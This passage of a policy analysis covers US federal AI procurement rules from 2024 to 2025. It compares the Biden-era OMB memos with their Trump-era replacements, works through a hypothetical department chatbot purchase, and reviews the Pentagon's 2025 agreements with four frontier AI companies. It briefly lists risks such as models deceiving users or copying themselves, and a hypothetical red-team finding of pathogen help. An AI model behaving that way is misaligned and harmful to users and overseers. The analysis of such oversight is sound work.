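Paragraph (v) required agencies to obtain documentation of a vendor's red-teaming results, which Biden's executive order had given them no right to see. The requirement applied regardless of how much computing power had gone into the model. Vendors were also to publish the documentation where feasible.

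The nine risk categories came from a longer list by NIST:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information
2. confabulation (false statements presented as fact)
3. dangerous or violent recommendations
4. data privacy
5. "human-AI configuration", which covers problems such as users relying too much on a system or a system deceiving them
6. information security violations
7. violations of copyright and other intellectual property
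8. obscene, degrading or abusive content
9. toxicity, bias and homogenization (outputs that become too alike)

The list mixes office problems, such as invented citations, with potential catastrophes, such as help with a biological weapon. It has no category for a model that copies itself, a risk that the reporting rules in Biden's order did cover. Agencies were encouraged but not required to ask for these categories. If an agency did not ask, a vendor could satisfy the red-teaming term by submitting the tests it had done, even if it had never tested its model for weapons knowledge.

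#### Documentation without a pass mark

OMB set no pass mark for dangerous capabilities. If red-teamers got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the vendor could satisfy the testing term by documenting the result and whatever it had done in response. The terms on harmful content required "best practices" and "best efforts", so a vendor could comply even if its model sometimes produced such content.

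A vendor could still lose a sale over a bad test result because agencies had to compare the safety of competing products. But OMB did not say how much weight to give safety relative to price or performance. An agency could write its own threshold into the contract, though a typical contracting office has nobody who can judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a weapon.

OMB had reasons to start with documentation. There was no agreed federal threshold for it to adopt in 2024, and a badly chosen one might have rewarded vendors for running easy tests. The memo was also only the "initial means" that Congress had asked for in the Advancing American AI Act. However, section 4(f) left each buyer to decide what to do about an unsafe model.

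### Worked example: a chatbot for a whole department

Suppose M-24-18 applies in full and stays in force, and a department wants to license a chatbot for all 40,000 staff, mainly to summarize documents and draft letters.

The exception for common commercial products does not cover the chatbot, because people use it mainly for its AI. Section 4(f) applies because staff in every bureau will have access to the chatbot and the department cannot list everything they will do with it.

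While planning the purchase, the department should decide whether the contract has to support uses that affect rights or safety. The office that handles disability claims would like the chatbot to recommend decisions. The department decides against this for now, so section 4(d) does not apply to the contract. It must still consider asking for protections against misuse, such as usage monitoring or a setting that prevents the chatbot from assessing claims.

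Suppose two vendors bid. The first reports that its model gave red-teamers useful steps toward growing a dangerous pathogen in 3 of 200 attempts, and that it then added a filter. The second reports extensive tests for false statements and offensive language, but none for biological weapons. If the department asked for tests in all nine categories, the second bid is incomplete. If it asked for none, both bids satisfy the testing term, and the second may look safer because its vendor never ran the test that would have revealed a similar problem. A careful department would therefore name the categories in the solicitation and ask the first vendor to repeat the 200 attempts with the filter in place.

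Six months after the department chooses the first vendor, the vendor replaces the model, and the new version makes more factual mistakes in letters. The contract entitles the department to documentation of the vendor's continuing tests. But because OMB put the terms on new versions and the 72-hour deadline in section 4(d), the vendor has to meet a performance standard before the switch or report the fault within three days only if the department negotiated those terms. A contract for fraud-detection software, by contrast, needs an incident-reporting term but no red-teaming records, because the software is not general-purpose generative AI.

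The claims office then persuades the department to let it use the chatbot after all. The use now affects rights, so the department must add the section 4(d) terms to a contract it has already signed. If the vendor refuses and the department cannot carry out the safeguards without those terms, the claims office must stop using the chatbot unless there is a waiver. If the vendor agrees, and its engineers conclude at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an update has made the chatbot misread dates on claims, the vendor must tell the department by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

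### Which contracts the terms reached

OMB set different start dates for different contracts.

| Contract | Start date | What applied |
|---|---|---|
| Existing contract for a rights-impacting or safety-impacting use | December 1, 2024 | Sections 4(d) and 4(e), and only paragraph (ii) of section 4(f) |
| New contract for such a use | December 1, 2024 | All relevant parts of the memo, including all of section 4(f) for a general-purpose generative AI contract |
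| Any other new contract | Solicitations issued from March 23, 2025 | All relevant parts of the memo |
| Any other contract that the agency renewed or extended | Renewals after March 23, 2025 | All relevant parts of the memo |

Agencies only had to consider paragraph (ii), which covers misuse. An agency that already had a chatbot contract in 2024 and let staff use the chatbot for decisions about people therefore did not have to ask for red-teaming results until the contract came up for renewal.

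Law firms broadly confirm these dates but differ on the details. In *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition Will Impact Government Contractors* (2024), Wiley writes that new and existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI must comply with the memo by December 1, and other contracts from March 23. Perkins Coie also limits the March date to contracts that do not concern such AI. Covington reads the December deadline more narrowly, as requiring agencies to add only the practices specific to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI to both new and existing contracts. Wiley's reading fits new contracts better, because Young required them to be consistent with the whole memo but listed particular sections for existing contracts.

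Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition* (2024) gives only the March date and describes the generative AI terms as "best practices". OMB used that phrase in a footnote, but the same footnote made the terms mandatory for general-purpose generative AI contracts.

The red-teaming term became mandatory for ordinary office chatbots on Sunday, March 23, 2025, leaving eight full working days before OMB rescinded the memo on April 3. A department that published its solicitation in that window would almost certainly have awarded the contract after the rescission, when it no longer had to include the term. The term could realistically have applied only to a renewal or an unusually fast purchase. For new chatbot contracts that supported rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses, the window was longer, about four months from December 1, 2024.

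Agencies had reason to wait even during those four months. President Trump's order of January 23, 2025, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-18. The deadline was March 24, one day after the memo's general start date, so a contracting officer drafting a solicitation in February knew that the terms might change almost as soon as they applied.

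OMB missed the deadline by ten days. Its new director, Russell Vought, replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The new memo has no red-teaming term for generative AI and no 72-hour reporting deadline. Vendors that had already agreed to the old terms remained bound by them.

It is unclear whether any vendor had. No solicitation or agency clause with the red-teaming term seems to have attracted public attention, although one may exist among the many notices on SAM.gov, the government's contracting portal. The government may not know either. FedScoop quotes a finding from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that four agencies, including the Department of Defense and the General Services Administration (the government's central purchasing agency), had no policy requiring staff to collect lessons from AI purchases.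 GAO cited contract terms on testing as an example of what those agencies were not recording and sharing.

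## The revocation and the replacement memos, January to April 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. On April 3, OMB replaced the two memos that had followed from it. The new memo on AI use, M-25-21, kept most of the duties on agencies that use AI for important decisions. The new memo on purchasing, M-25-22, left out the terms that would have required vendors of general-purpose chatbots to hand over red-teaming results and guard against harmful content.

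### From revocation to replacement

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda on subjects from pandemic testing to offshore drilling. Biden's AI order was one line in the list. In the opening paragraph, Trump criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate rules but does not mention AI.

The revocation ended the order's reporting duties for developers of very large models. The OMB memos, which also rested on the two AI statutes, stayed in force until OMB withdrew them. Agencies therefore still had to test their AI for disparities under M-24-10, although the memo took its definitions of "equity" and "algorithmic discrimination" from another Biden order, on racial equity, which Trump revoked the same day as the AI order.

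Trump signed Executive Order 14179 three days later. Its text in the Federal Register refers to Biden's order as already "revoked", though people often credit Order 14179 with the revocation, and the administration has done so too. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet the White House issued the day Trump signed the order, lists the revocation among its effects. In December 2025, Trump wrote in another order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that he had acted under Order 14179 to revoke "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

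Order 14179 required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance", and grant "all available exemptions" until those changes were final. The obvious exemption from M-24-10 was a waiver, although a chief AI officer still had to make the written finding the memo required.

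A separate clause of Trump's order gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memos "as necessary" to fit the new policy. Trump did not tell OMB to abolish them, and Congress required a memo on AI use in any case. OMB sent the replacements to agencies on April 3 and published them on April 7, according to DLA Piper's *White House releases guidance for AI acquisition and use in government* (2025).

### The administration's reasons

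In January the White House objected mainly to the effect of Biden's order on companies, saying it had set "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" for businesses developing and deploying AI that would stifle innovation. That complaint applies more to the reporting requirement for large models than to the OMB memos, which bound only agencies.

By April the argument was about the government's own use of AI. In the fact sheet *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (White House, 2025), the administration rejected its predecessor's "risk-averse approach" and promised to end "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" while maintaining strong protections for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, said in a press release (White House, 2025) that agencies had experienced "a widening gap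 in adopting AI", which he attributed largely to "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

Barbaccia gave no figures and did not say what the gap was between. M-24-18 cannot have caused much of it, since the memo had applied to most AI contracts for only eleven days. M-24-10 is a more plausible cause, because its safeguards had been mandatory since December 2024 and agencies had spent months preparing for them. The phrase "outdated procurement processes" also covers purchasing rules much older than either memo.

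Langevin, a critic of the new rules, lends the complaint some support in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists. The paper refers to an earlier finding that agencies and vendors struggled with AI guidance added to ordinary procurement rules. They were particularly unsure when in a purchase to do the risk and impact assessments.

The April fact sheet also says that the new purchasing memo "removes burdensome agency reporting requirements". The memo did drop two documents that Young had required each chief AI officer to send OMB: a progress report on internal cooperation over AI purchases, and a plan for coordinating with the agency's other senior officials. Both were due within 180 days, by March 23, 2025, so the deadline had already passed when OMB lifted the requirements.

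### What counts as high-impact AI

In M-25-21, OMB merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on

- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organization,
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs,
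- their access to critical government resources or services,
- human health and safety,
- critical infrastructure or public safety, or
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information.

This definition is close to the two old ones combined, although OMB no longer lists harm to the environment. The wording differs slightly between the new memos. In a footnote to M-25-22, Vought describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, which would cover less because a decision can have only one primary basis. But the footnote also adopts the meaning given in M-25-21, so the broader wording there should prevail.

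OMB changed the list of presumed uses more than the definition. The new list has fifteen groups, while the old safety and rights lists had fourteen each. It still includes medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police, immigration risk assessments and fraud detection in government services. Elections are no longer listed by name, though voting systems may count as critical infrastructure.

The presumption that safeguards apply is narrower. It used to cover any AI that would significantly influence an outcome in a listed area, but now covers AI only if it is already a principal basis for the decision. An official who considers a fraud score just one input among many therefore no longer starts by presuming that safeguards apply. M-25-21 still says that AI can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision.

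Agencies can also take a listed use out of the category more easily. The chief AI officer no longer has to make this decision personally, but "an appropriate agency official" must notify the chief AI officer in writing. The body of the memo requires the agency to give OMB the determination only on request. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision with its justification.

### The seven minimum practices

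For each high-impact use, an agency must

1. test the AI before deployment and prepare plans for reducing its risks;
2. complete an impact assessment;
3. monitor the AI for harm to its performance or security and for possible violations of privacy and civil rights law;
4. train and assess the people who operate it;
5. ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give people affected by its decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate; and
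7. give users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate.

OMB kept most of the impact assessment's contents, such as the AI's purpose, expected benefits, data and potential effects. It added an analysis of costs and savings, and a signature from the person who accepts the risk. An independent reviewer inside the agency must check the assessment for gaps, and the person signing must see the reviewer's comments.

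The signature shows who accepted the risk if the system goes wrong. But OMB also told agencies to let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level", and encouraged agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the project's results. These officials know the work well, but they also have the most to gain from approving the AI. M-24-10 had advised agencies not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. M-25-21 has no equivalent sentence, though agencies must still stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks.

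M-24-10 set some duties only for AI that affected rights. When OMB merged the two categories, it had to extend each of these duties to all high-impact AI or drop it. OMB extended appeals to safety cases, but dropped the duties to compare accuracy across demographic groups, notify people of adverse decisions and offer a general opt-out.

### Waivers, pilots and the 365-day deadline

The sentence that sets the test for a waiver is the same in the old and new memos, and agencies must still report, certify and publish their waivers. Langevin wrongly calls the new standard broader and more permissive than Biden's, and the National Law Review wrongly lists waivers among the differences between the memos.

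The exemption for pilot programs is new. An agency may run a pilot without the minimum practices if it is "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. The agency must let people opt in and out when possible, and apply the practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum number of people or months. M-24-10 had exempted controlled testing but not testing in real-world conditions, so the pilot exemption probably loosens the requirements more than anything in the text on waivers.

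Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had implemented the practices. They had to safely discontinue any use that did not comply. OMB did not say whether that rule applied before the deadline, but an agency could reasonably assume that it did not. M-24-10's deadline had already passed, so the new deadline suspended a duty that was in force. Extensions under the old memo would have run out by December 2025, so agencies that had one gained about four more months.

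### Duties to speed adoption

In M-25-21, OMB treats slow adoption as a problem for agencies to fix. The largest agencies had to publish strategies for removing barriers to AI and, within 90 days, convene a governance board chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent. Every agency had to name or retain a chief AI officer within 60 days. Agencies also had to share their custom AI code across the government, with exceptions for reasons such as legal restrictions and security risks. OMB told agencies to write a policy on generative AI with "adequate safeguards", which it left them to define.

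The White House described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". These officers also grant waivers, certify pilots and oversee compliance, so the advocacy role worsens a conflict of interest that already existed under M-24-10.

In M-24-18, Young had already encouraged agencies to give staff secure generative AI for experiments and low-risk office work. The replacement memos emphasized adoption more and attached more deadlines to it.

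### M-25-22: how agencies should buy

In M-25-22, Vought strongly encouraged agencies to use performance-based buying, in which the agency describes the result it needs and leaves the method to the vendor. For example, a department buying a chatbot might ask for letters with few factual errors and say how it will count them. A "quality assurance surveillance plan" sets out how staff will check the results, and the contract can reward a vendor for doing well. The approach suits a market where products change every few months, but an agency learns only about what it measures. Counting errors in letters will not show whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

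Contracts must also protect agencies against vendor lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes too expensive. The terms can require the vendor to share knowledge with agency staff, make data and models portable, price and license its products clearly, and give the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract. Lock-in affects safety as well as cost, because an agency that cannot leave a vendor has little leverage when it asks for a test or a repair.

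Vendors may never use an agency's non-public inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Young had listed a similar ban as a best practice. Vought made it part of the process agencies should follow for government data, and contracts must include terms consistent with that process. The ban does not stop a vendor from training a model solely for the agency.

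Vought also declared it federal policy to "buy American" and to maximize the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States", where the law allows. The memo doesn't define an American AI product or specify how much weight agencies should give this preference against price or quality. A chatbot that an American company builds on a Chinese model with downloadable weights might or might not qualify, depending on which part of the work the agency considers.

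M-25-22 is stricter than its predecessor about some kinds of testing. Young had required contracts to give agencies access for regular evaluation, but only for AI that affected rights or safety. Vought extended this requirement to AI contracts generally, where applicable. Agencies must also test competing products before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable".

### Old and new rules compared

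The upper part of the table compares M-24-10 with M-25-21. The lower part, starting at "Testing access", compares M-24-18 with M-25-22. "Dropped" means OMB no longer requires or recommends the item in the new memos. An agency may still ask for it, and other laws may require something similar.

| Item | Biden administration | Trump administration | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping non-compliant use | Must | Must | Kept |
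| Pre-deployment testing | Must, in conditions close to real use | Must, with less detail on method | Kept |
| Impact assessment | Must | Must, with cost analysis and signed risk acceptance | Kept |
| Independent evaluation | Reviewer checks assessment, test results and whether benefits outweigh risks | Reviewer looks for gaps in the assessment | Weakened |
| Equity assessment: testing for disparities between groups | Must, for rights-impacting AI | None | Dropped |
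| Equity assessment: recording use of data on protected groups | Must, for rights-impacting AI | Must, for high-impact AI | Kept |
| Monitoring | Human review and new tests at least yearly | Periodic, where feasible | Weakened |
| Notice to people of adverse decisions | Must, for rights-impacting AI | None | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | High-impact AI, when appropriate | Kept |
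| Opt-out | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Pilots only, when possible | Weakened |
| Public consultation | Must consult affected communities | Must accept feedback, where appropriate | Weakened |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides | Same test | Kept |
| Exemption for real-world pilots | None | Limited pilots | Added |
| Testing access for the agency | Must, for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | Must, for AI contracts generally | Kept, wider |
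| Agency's freedom to disclose test results | Contract must not restrict it | Contract must not restrict internal disclosure | Weakened |
| Vendor's results on discrimination | Must, where appropriate | None | Dropped |
| Incident reporting by vendor | 72 hours or "timely", where practicable | None | Dropped |
| Red-teaming records | Must, for general-purpose generative AI | None | Dropped |
| Safeguards against harmful content | Must, for general-purpose generative AI | None | Dropped |
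| Watermarking or similar marking | Must, for general-purpose generative AI | None | Dropped |
| Protection against lock-in | Must, where relevant and practicable | Must, where applicable | Kept |
| Ban on training with agency data | Best practice | Part of required data terms | Kept, stronger |
| Preference for American AI | None | Federal policy | Added |

Some of the dropped items have partial substitutes. Vought encouraged agencies to require vendors to correct behavior "defined as unacceptable", and an agency could include violent or illegal content in that definition. He also promised "playbooks" on buying generative AI and biometric systems, which might restore some of the detail. M-25-21 lists outputs that "lower the barrier" to intentional harm among the ways AI can create risk, but that passage only defines risk and does not require anyone to test for such outputs.

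### The department chatbot under the new rules

If the department in the earlier example, which wants a chatbot for 40,000 staff, issues its solicitation in October 2025, a team from several offices must first identify reasonably foreseeable uses. The claims office has already said that it wants the chatbot to recommend decisions, so a high-impact use is likely during the contract. Where practicable, the department must say so in the solicitation, and it must tell bidders what documentation it will need. Under M-24-18, the department could have left that use out of the contract and dealt with it later.

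The same two vendors bid. The department has both chatbots summarize documents and draft letters on its own network, and it scores the results. It does not have to ask either vendor about red-teaming. The first vendor does not have to disclose that its model gave red-teamers help with a dangerous pathogen, and it might lose the sale if it did. The second vendor has never run such a test. The department could add its own red-teaming term, but nothing in M-25-22 would suggest one to a contracting officer.

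Suppose the first vendor wins and replaces the model six months later. The department has kept 500 test letters that the vendor cannot see, and it runs them every quarter. The old version made a factual mistake in 10 of them (2 percent), and the new version makes one in 25 (5 percent). If the department took OMB's advice and set a maximum of 3 percent for new versions, it can make the vendor fix the model or restore the old version. M-24-18 would have entitled the department to the vendor's own test records, but it did not guarantee regular access for independent tests of an ordinary office chatbot.

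When the claims office starts using the chatbot, the department must apply the seven practices, and the contract must support them. If the vendor's engineers discover that an update makes the chatbot misread dates on claims, they have no 72-hour deadline to report the problem unless the department negotiated one. If no claimant or employee notices the problem, the department may not find it until the next quarterly test. Claimants the department wrongly refuses can appeal, but M-25-21 does not require it to tell them that AI was involved.

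The department is therefore better able to catch everyday errors itself, but it is less likely to hear about rare, dangerous behavior or faults that only the vendor can see.

### Continuity, or removal of the safety content?

Several early readers saw mostly continuity with earlier policy. The National Law Review's *White House Unveils Government-Wide Plan to Streamline AI Integration* (2025) describes the April policy as building on Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked eleven weeks earlier. Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* reports that legal experts recognized themes from previous administrations, and that the ACLU stressed the need for ongoing monitoring and human oversight. M-25-21 keeps both, though OMB weakened the monitoring.

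The table largely supports this reading for conditions on how agencies use AI. OMB kept testing, impact assessments, human oversight, appeals, the rule on stopping use and the central phrase "a principal basis". The exception is discrimination, where OMB removed the duty to look for disparities. An agency still has to record possible harm to civil rights, but if it never compares error rates between groups, it may have nothing to record. Langevin describes this as a move from preventing discrimination to offering remedies afterwards. Remedies depend on people complaining, and a claimant who sees only their own decision cannot tell whether the software makes more mistakes with people of the same race or age.

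The two replacement memos together still contain safety content, but OMB removed it from the terms for general-purpose models. It dropped the requirements for red-teaming records, safeguards against harmful content and marking of generated media, along with the incident reports that M-24-18 had required for riskier uses. These were the terms most likely to benefit people outside government. The White House said that the policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction".

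It is less certain how much the government lost by this. The red-teaming term set no passing standard and had hardly begun to apply, so OMB mostly gave up information that agencies would have collected later. Some developers publish safety test results voluntarily, and a determined agency can still ask for them. But developers can stop publishing whenever they like, and one agency asking for records has much less leverage than every agency asking for the same ones.

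Langevin worries most about the wider discretion that M-25-21 gives agencies. A department with experienced staff can build a serious review process of its own, but a small agency may struggle to, even if its AI affects people on low incomes or in the criminal justice system. M-24-10 was also demanding for small agencies, as its critics said at the time, but it gave them more instructions to follow.

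### The interval between the purchasing rules

M-25-22 rescinded M-24-18 on April 3, 2025, but its own requirements applied only to solicitations issued on or after September 30, 180 days later, and to renewals after that date. Vought included no clause keeping the old terms in force until then, so for almost six months no OMB memo required agencies to put AI-specific terms in new contracts. OMB had also given agencies 180 days to prepare for M-24-18, but in 2024 there was no earlier purchasing memo to rescind.

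Apart from M-24-18's terms in contracts already signed, other rules still applied:

- M-25-21 took effect at once. It encouraged agencies to document a product's capabilities, limitations and training data, and to test it in real conditions. It also advised them to protect their data from unauthorized use in training.
- Agencies had to follow the principles in Executive Order 13960, and the general rules on procurement, privacy and information security. An official had to approve the security of an information system before it went live, for example, but that approval did not depend on red-teaming a model for weapons knowledge.

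An agency buying AI for a high-impact use, unlike one buying ordinary office chatbots, also had a practical reason to ask the vendor for more information. It would need that information for its impact assessment by April 2026, and would have less leverage to get it after signing the contract.

The interval's effects could last well beyond September. If a department issued a solicitation on September 15, 2025, and awarded a contract with a one-year first term in January 2026, M-25-22 would not apply until the department renewed the contract in January 2027. September 30 was also the last day of the federal fiscal year, by which many agencies commit money that would otherwise expire. An agency that exercised an annual renewal by that day avoided the new terms for another year.

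Meanwhile, in August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) launched USAi.gov, a platform for spreading general-purpose AI across the government. Langevin notes concerns that it could lead to hasty adoption without proper oversight. The supporting material for buyers also came late. The GSA had until October 20 to set up a shared repository of contract language and other resources, and agencies had until December 29 to update their purchasing procedures. Contracting officers therefore had to start applying M-25-22 up to three months before their agencies' updated procedures were due.

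## Defense contracts for four frontier AI companies, June to December 2025

In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. All four are frontier AI companies, meaning developers of the most capable general-purpose models. At the time, no OMB memo required agencies to put AI-specific terms in new contracts. OMB's AI procurement memos exempt military systems, so they would not have covered much of the planned work anyway.

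### What the Pentagon agreed to buy

The Pentagon announced OpenAI's award first, on June 16, the same day OpenAI (2025) launched its OpenAI for Government program. CDAO (2025) announced the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14 and said all four awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An agentic system takes actions as well as producing text. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* explains that a chatbot can suggest hotels for a vacation, while an agent can book one with your credit card.

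CDAO did not list the mission areas, but its chief, Doug Matty, mentioned warfighting, intelligence, business and office information systems. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*, Google offered its AI chips and ready-made agents, and Anthropic had just introduced Claude models for operational planning and intelligence analysis. xAI promised custom models for classified settings and engineers with security clearances.

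Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) describes each July award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement", and the Department of War notice for OpenAI uses the same words, so the standard procurement clauses did not apply. Two news articles describe the awards in ways the notices do not support. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* calls them indefinite-delivery contracts, an ordinary form under which an agency orders work as needed. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* describes the four companies as competing for task orders.

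At signing, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company. The total was just under $8 million, or 1 percent of the combined $800 million ceiling. The contract database HigherGov's entry for the OpenAI agreement, *HQ08832590012*, still showed about $2 million obligated at the end of March 2026. By then the department had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its listed potential value by one dollar. The database's entries for the other three companies date from August 2025, so they can't show any later spending. The department could also have paid the companies through other contracts.

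One of the July notices names AIQ Phase LLC, of San Francisco, instead of xAI. This is almost certainly xAI's agreement, since CDAO announced four companies and the notices name the other three, but neither the announcement nor the notices connect AIQ Phase to xAI.

### How CDAO chose the companies

HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* records the AIQ Phase award as competed through a "program solicitation", as do the entries for the other three awards. The field for the number of bidders reads "not applicable". CDAO did not explain in its announcement how it compared companies or whether it considered safety. It said only that it used its "organic acquisition authority", meaning it could make the awards itself.

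Some evidence suggests that xAI joined late. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025), a press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, quotes a former Pentagon contracting official as saying that the xAI contract "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), a Verge article that Warren's office reposted, adds that nobody had considered xAI for such a contract before March 2025. Both accounts may come from the same former employee, whom NBC News had interviewed in July. If they are right, xAI received the contract about four months after it was first considered.

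The choice mattered more than $2 million would suggest, because a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition.

### The national security memorandum and its framework

CDAO wanted the models for both "warfighting and enterprise domains", so different rules applied to different parts of the work. Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025) notes that OMB's April guidance exempted national security and defense systems. This slightly overstates the exemption, because one of the April memos, M-25-21, still covers the Pentagon's routine business systems.

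President Biden had issued separate rules for the exempt systems. His 2023 executive order called for a national security memorandum on AI, later known as NSM-25, which he signed on October 24, 2024. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes the nearly 40-page document as the most comprehensive statement of US policy on AI and national security to that date. The memorandum directed agencies to procure the most powerful AI systems for purposes such as cybersecurity and counterintelligence (Axios, 2024), and restrictions were not its main focus.

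The restrictions were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which DataGuidance describes as the national security counterpart of M-24-10. Unlike M-24-10, the framework banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
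- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff; or
- remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Several of these bans are conditional. The one on casualty estimates, for example, does not apply if an agency tests the system properly and supervises its use.

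The framework's second category was "high-impact" uses, which covered risks to national security, international norms and democratic values as well as to rights and safety. OMB adopted the term for civilian AI six months later. Agencies could proceed with such uses if they assessed the risks and benefits, tested the system in realistic conditions, trained its operators, kept people responsible for decisions and monitored the results. Military uses also had to stay within a human chain of command and follow an international declaration on responsible military AI that the United States had announced in November 2023.

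Like the OMB memos, the framework applied primarily to the government (AGORA, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024), and to companies only through their agreements.

President Trump could have rescinded the Biden memorandum on his first day, as LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out at the time. He revoked the executive order behind it but left the memorandum in place. It was presumably subject to the review he ordered in Executive Order 14179, but he did not replace it until June 5, 2026, when he signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, the Biden memorandum had governed national security AI until then. It was therefore formally in force when CDAO signed all four agreements, but it is not publicly known whether CDAO applied it to them.

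The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the replacement called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC objected that the new memorandum tells agencies to respect constitutional rights and privacy but gives them little information on how. Agencies lost the old framework's prohibitions on specific uses and the concrete steps it had set out.

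### The department's own policies

The Pentagon had its own AI rules, which did not depend on Biden's memorandum. Under five ethical principles in place since 2020, its AI systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" includes testing a system for defined uses, and "governable" includes being able to switch it off. A 2022 strategy set out how offices should put the principles into practice. The Pentagon has also issued guidance on managing cybersecurity risks when it acquires and uses AI.

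Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons. It requires realistic testing and that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive restricts such weapons but does not ban them. It would rarely apply to a chatbot, because a model that suggests targets to an officer is not a weapon system.

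The same model could therefore fall under quite different rules depending on what staff did with it:

| Use of the model in July 2025 | Main safety rules |
|---|---|
| Summarizing news for a press office | General security and privacy rules |
| Ranking civilian staff for promotion on a personnel system | M-25-21's seven minimum practices, with a deadline of April 2026 |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike | National security framework: banned without rigorous testing and trained oversight |
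| Selecting and firing on targets without an operator | Directive 3000.09: testing and senior approval |

All of these depend on officials inside the department, which was losing some of the people who did this work. Khlaaf, a safety engineer quoted below, said the department had recently halved its operational testing office. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI* reports that experts were unsure whether CDAO still had anyone working on responsible AI after a shakeup.

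### What is public about safety terms

The award notices do not mention any safety terms. CDAO's announcement refers to risk once, in a sentence praising the companies for their work on the "benefits and risks" of their technology. The agreements may contain safety terms, such as a duty to share test results or report a failure, but the department has not released them.

DefenseScoop asked CDAO what it had done before the awards to establish that the models could be trusted for defense work. A defense official replied that the department "will assess both the opportunities and risks" as part of the prototyping, and that it was using "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official declined to elaborate. The official described an assessment that would take place after the awards and did not say whether anyone had tested the models beforehand.

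Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI office, told DefenseScoop that this was a missed opportunity. He thought the official could simply have said that CDAO would work with the companies on testing and red-teaming. He also wanted to know whether the department had received the models' weights, which would allow much deeper testing than ordinary access. Anthropic said it does "rigorous safety testing" and does not share its weights, but gave no details of any tests for the Pentagon. The other three companies did not respond.

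Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that proper test and evaluation usually takes much longer than CDAO took to make these awards. She also said the published results suggested that the models would not meet the usual standard for critical military systems. She accepted that some experimental contracts need no prior testing, but said these did, because CDAO had said they were for critical national security problems. Experiments can also do harm. For example, if the department fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on military data, an outsider may be able to extract some of that data by studying the model's answers.

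The department's best defense is that a prototype agreement is a way to find out whether something works. It had committed little money, at $2 million per company, and had studied generative AI for almost 18 months in an earlier task force, although not these products. That defense is reasonable for a trial on test data but weaker for a model that staff already use in real work. CDAO's announcement described both, since alongside the prototypes CDAO was giving combatant commands and other offices general access to generative AI models through an Army platform.

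### xAI and the Grok incident

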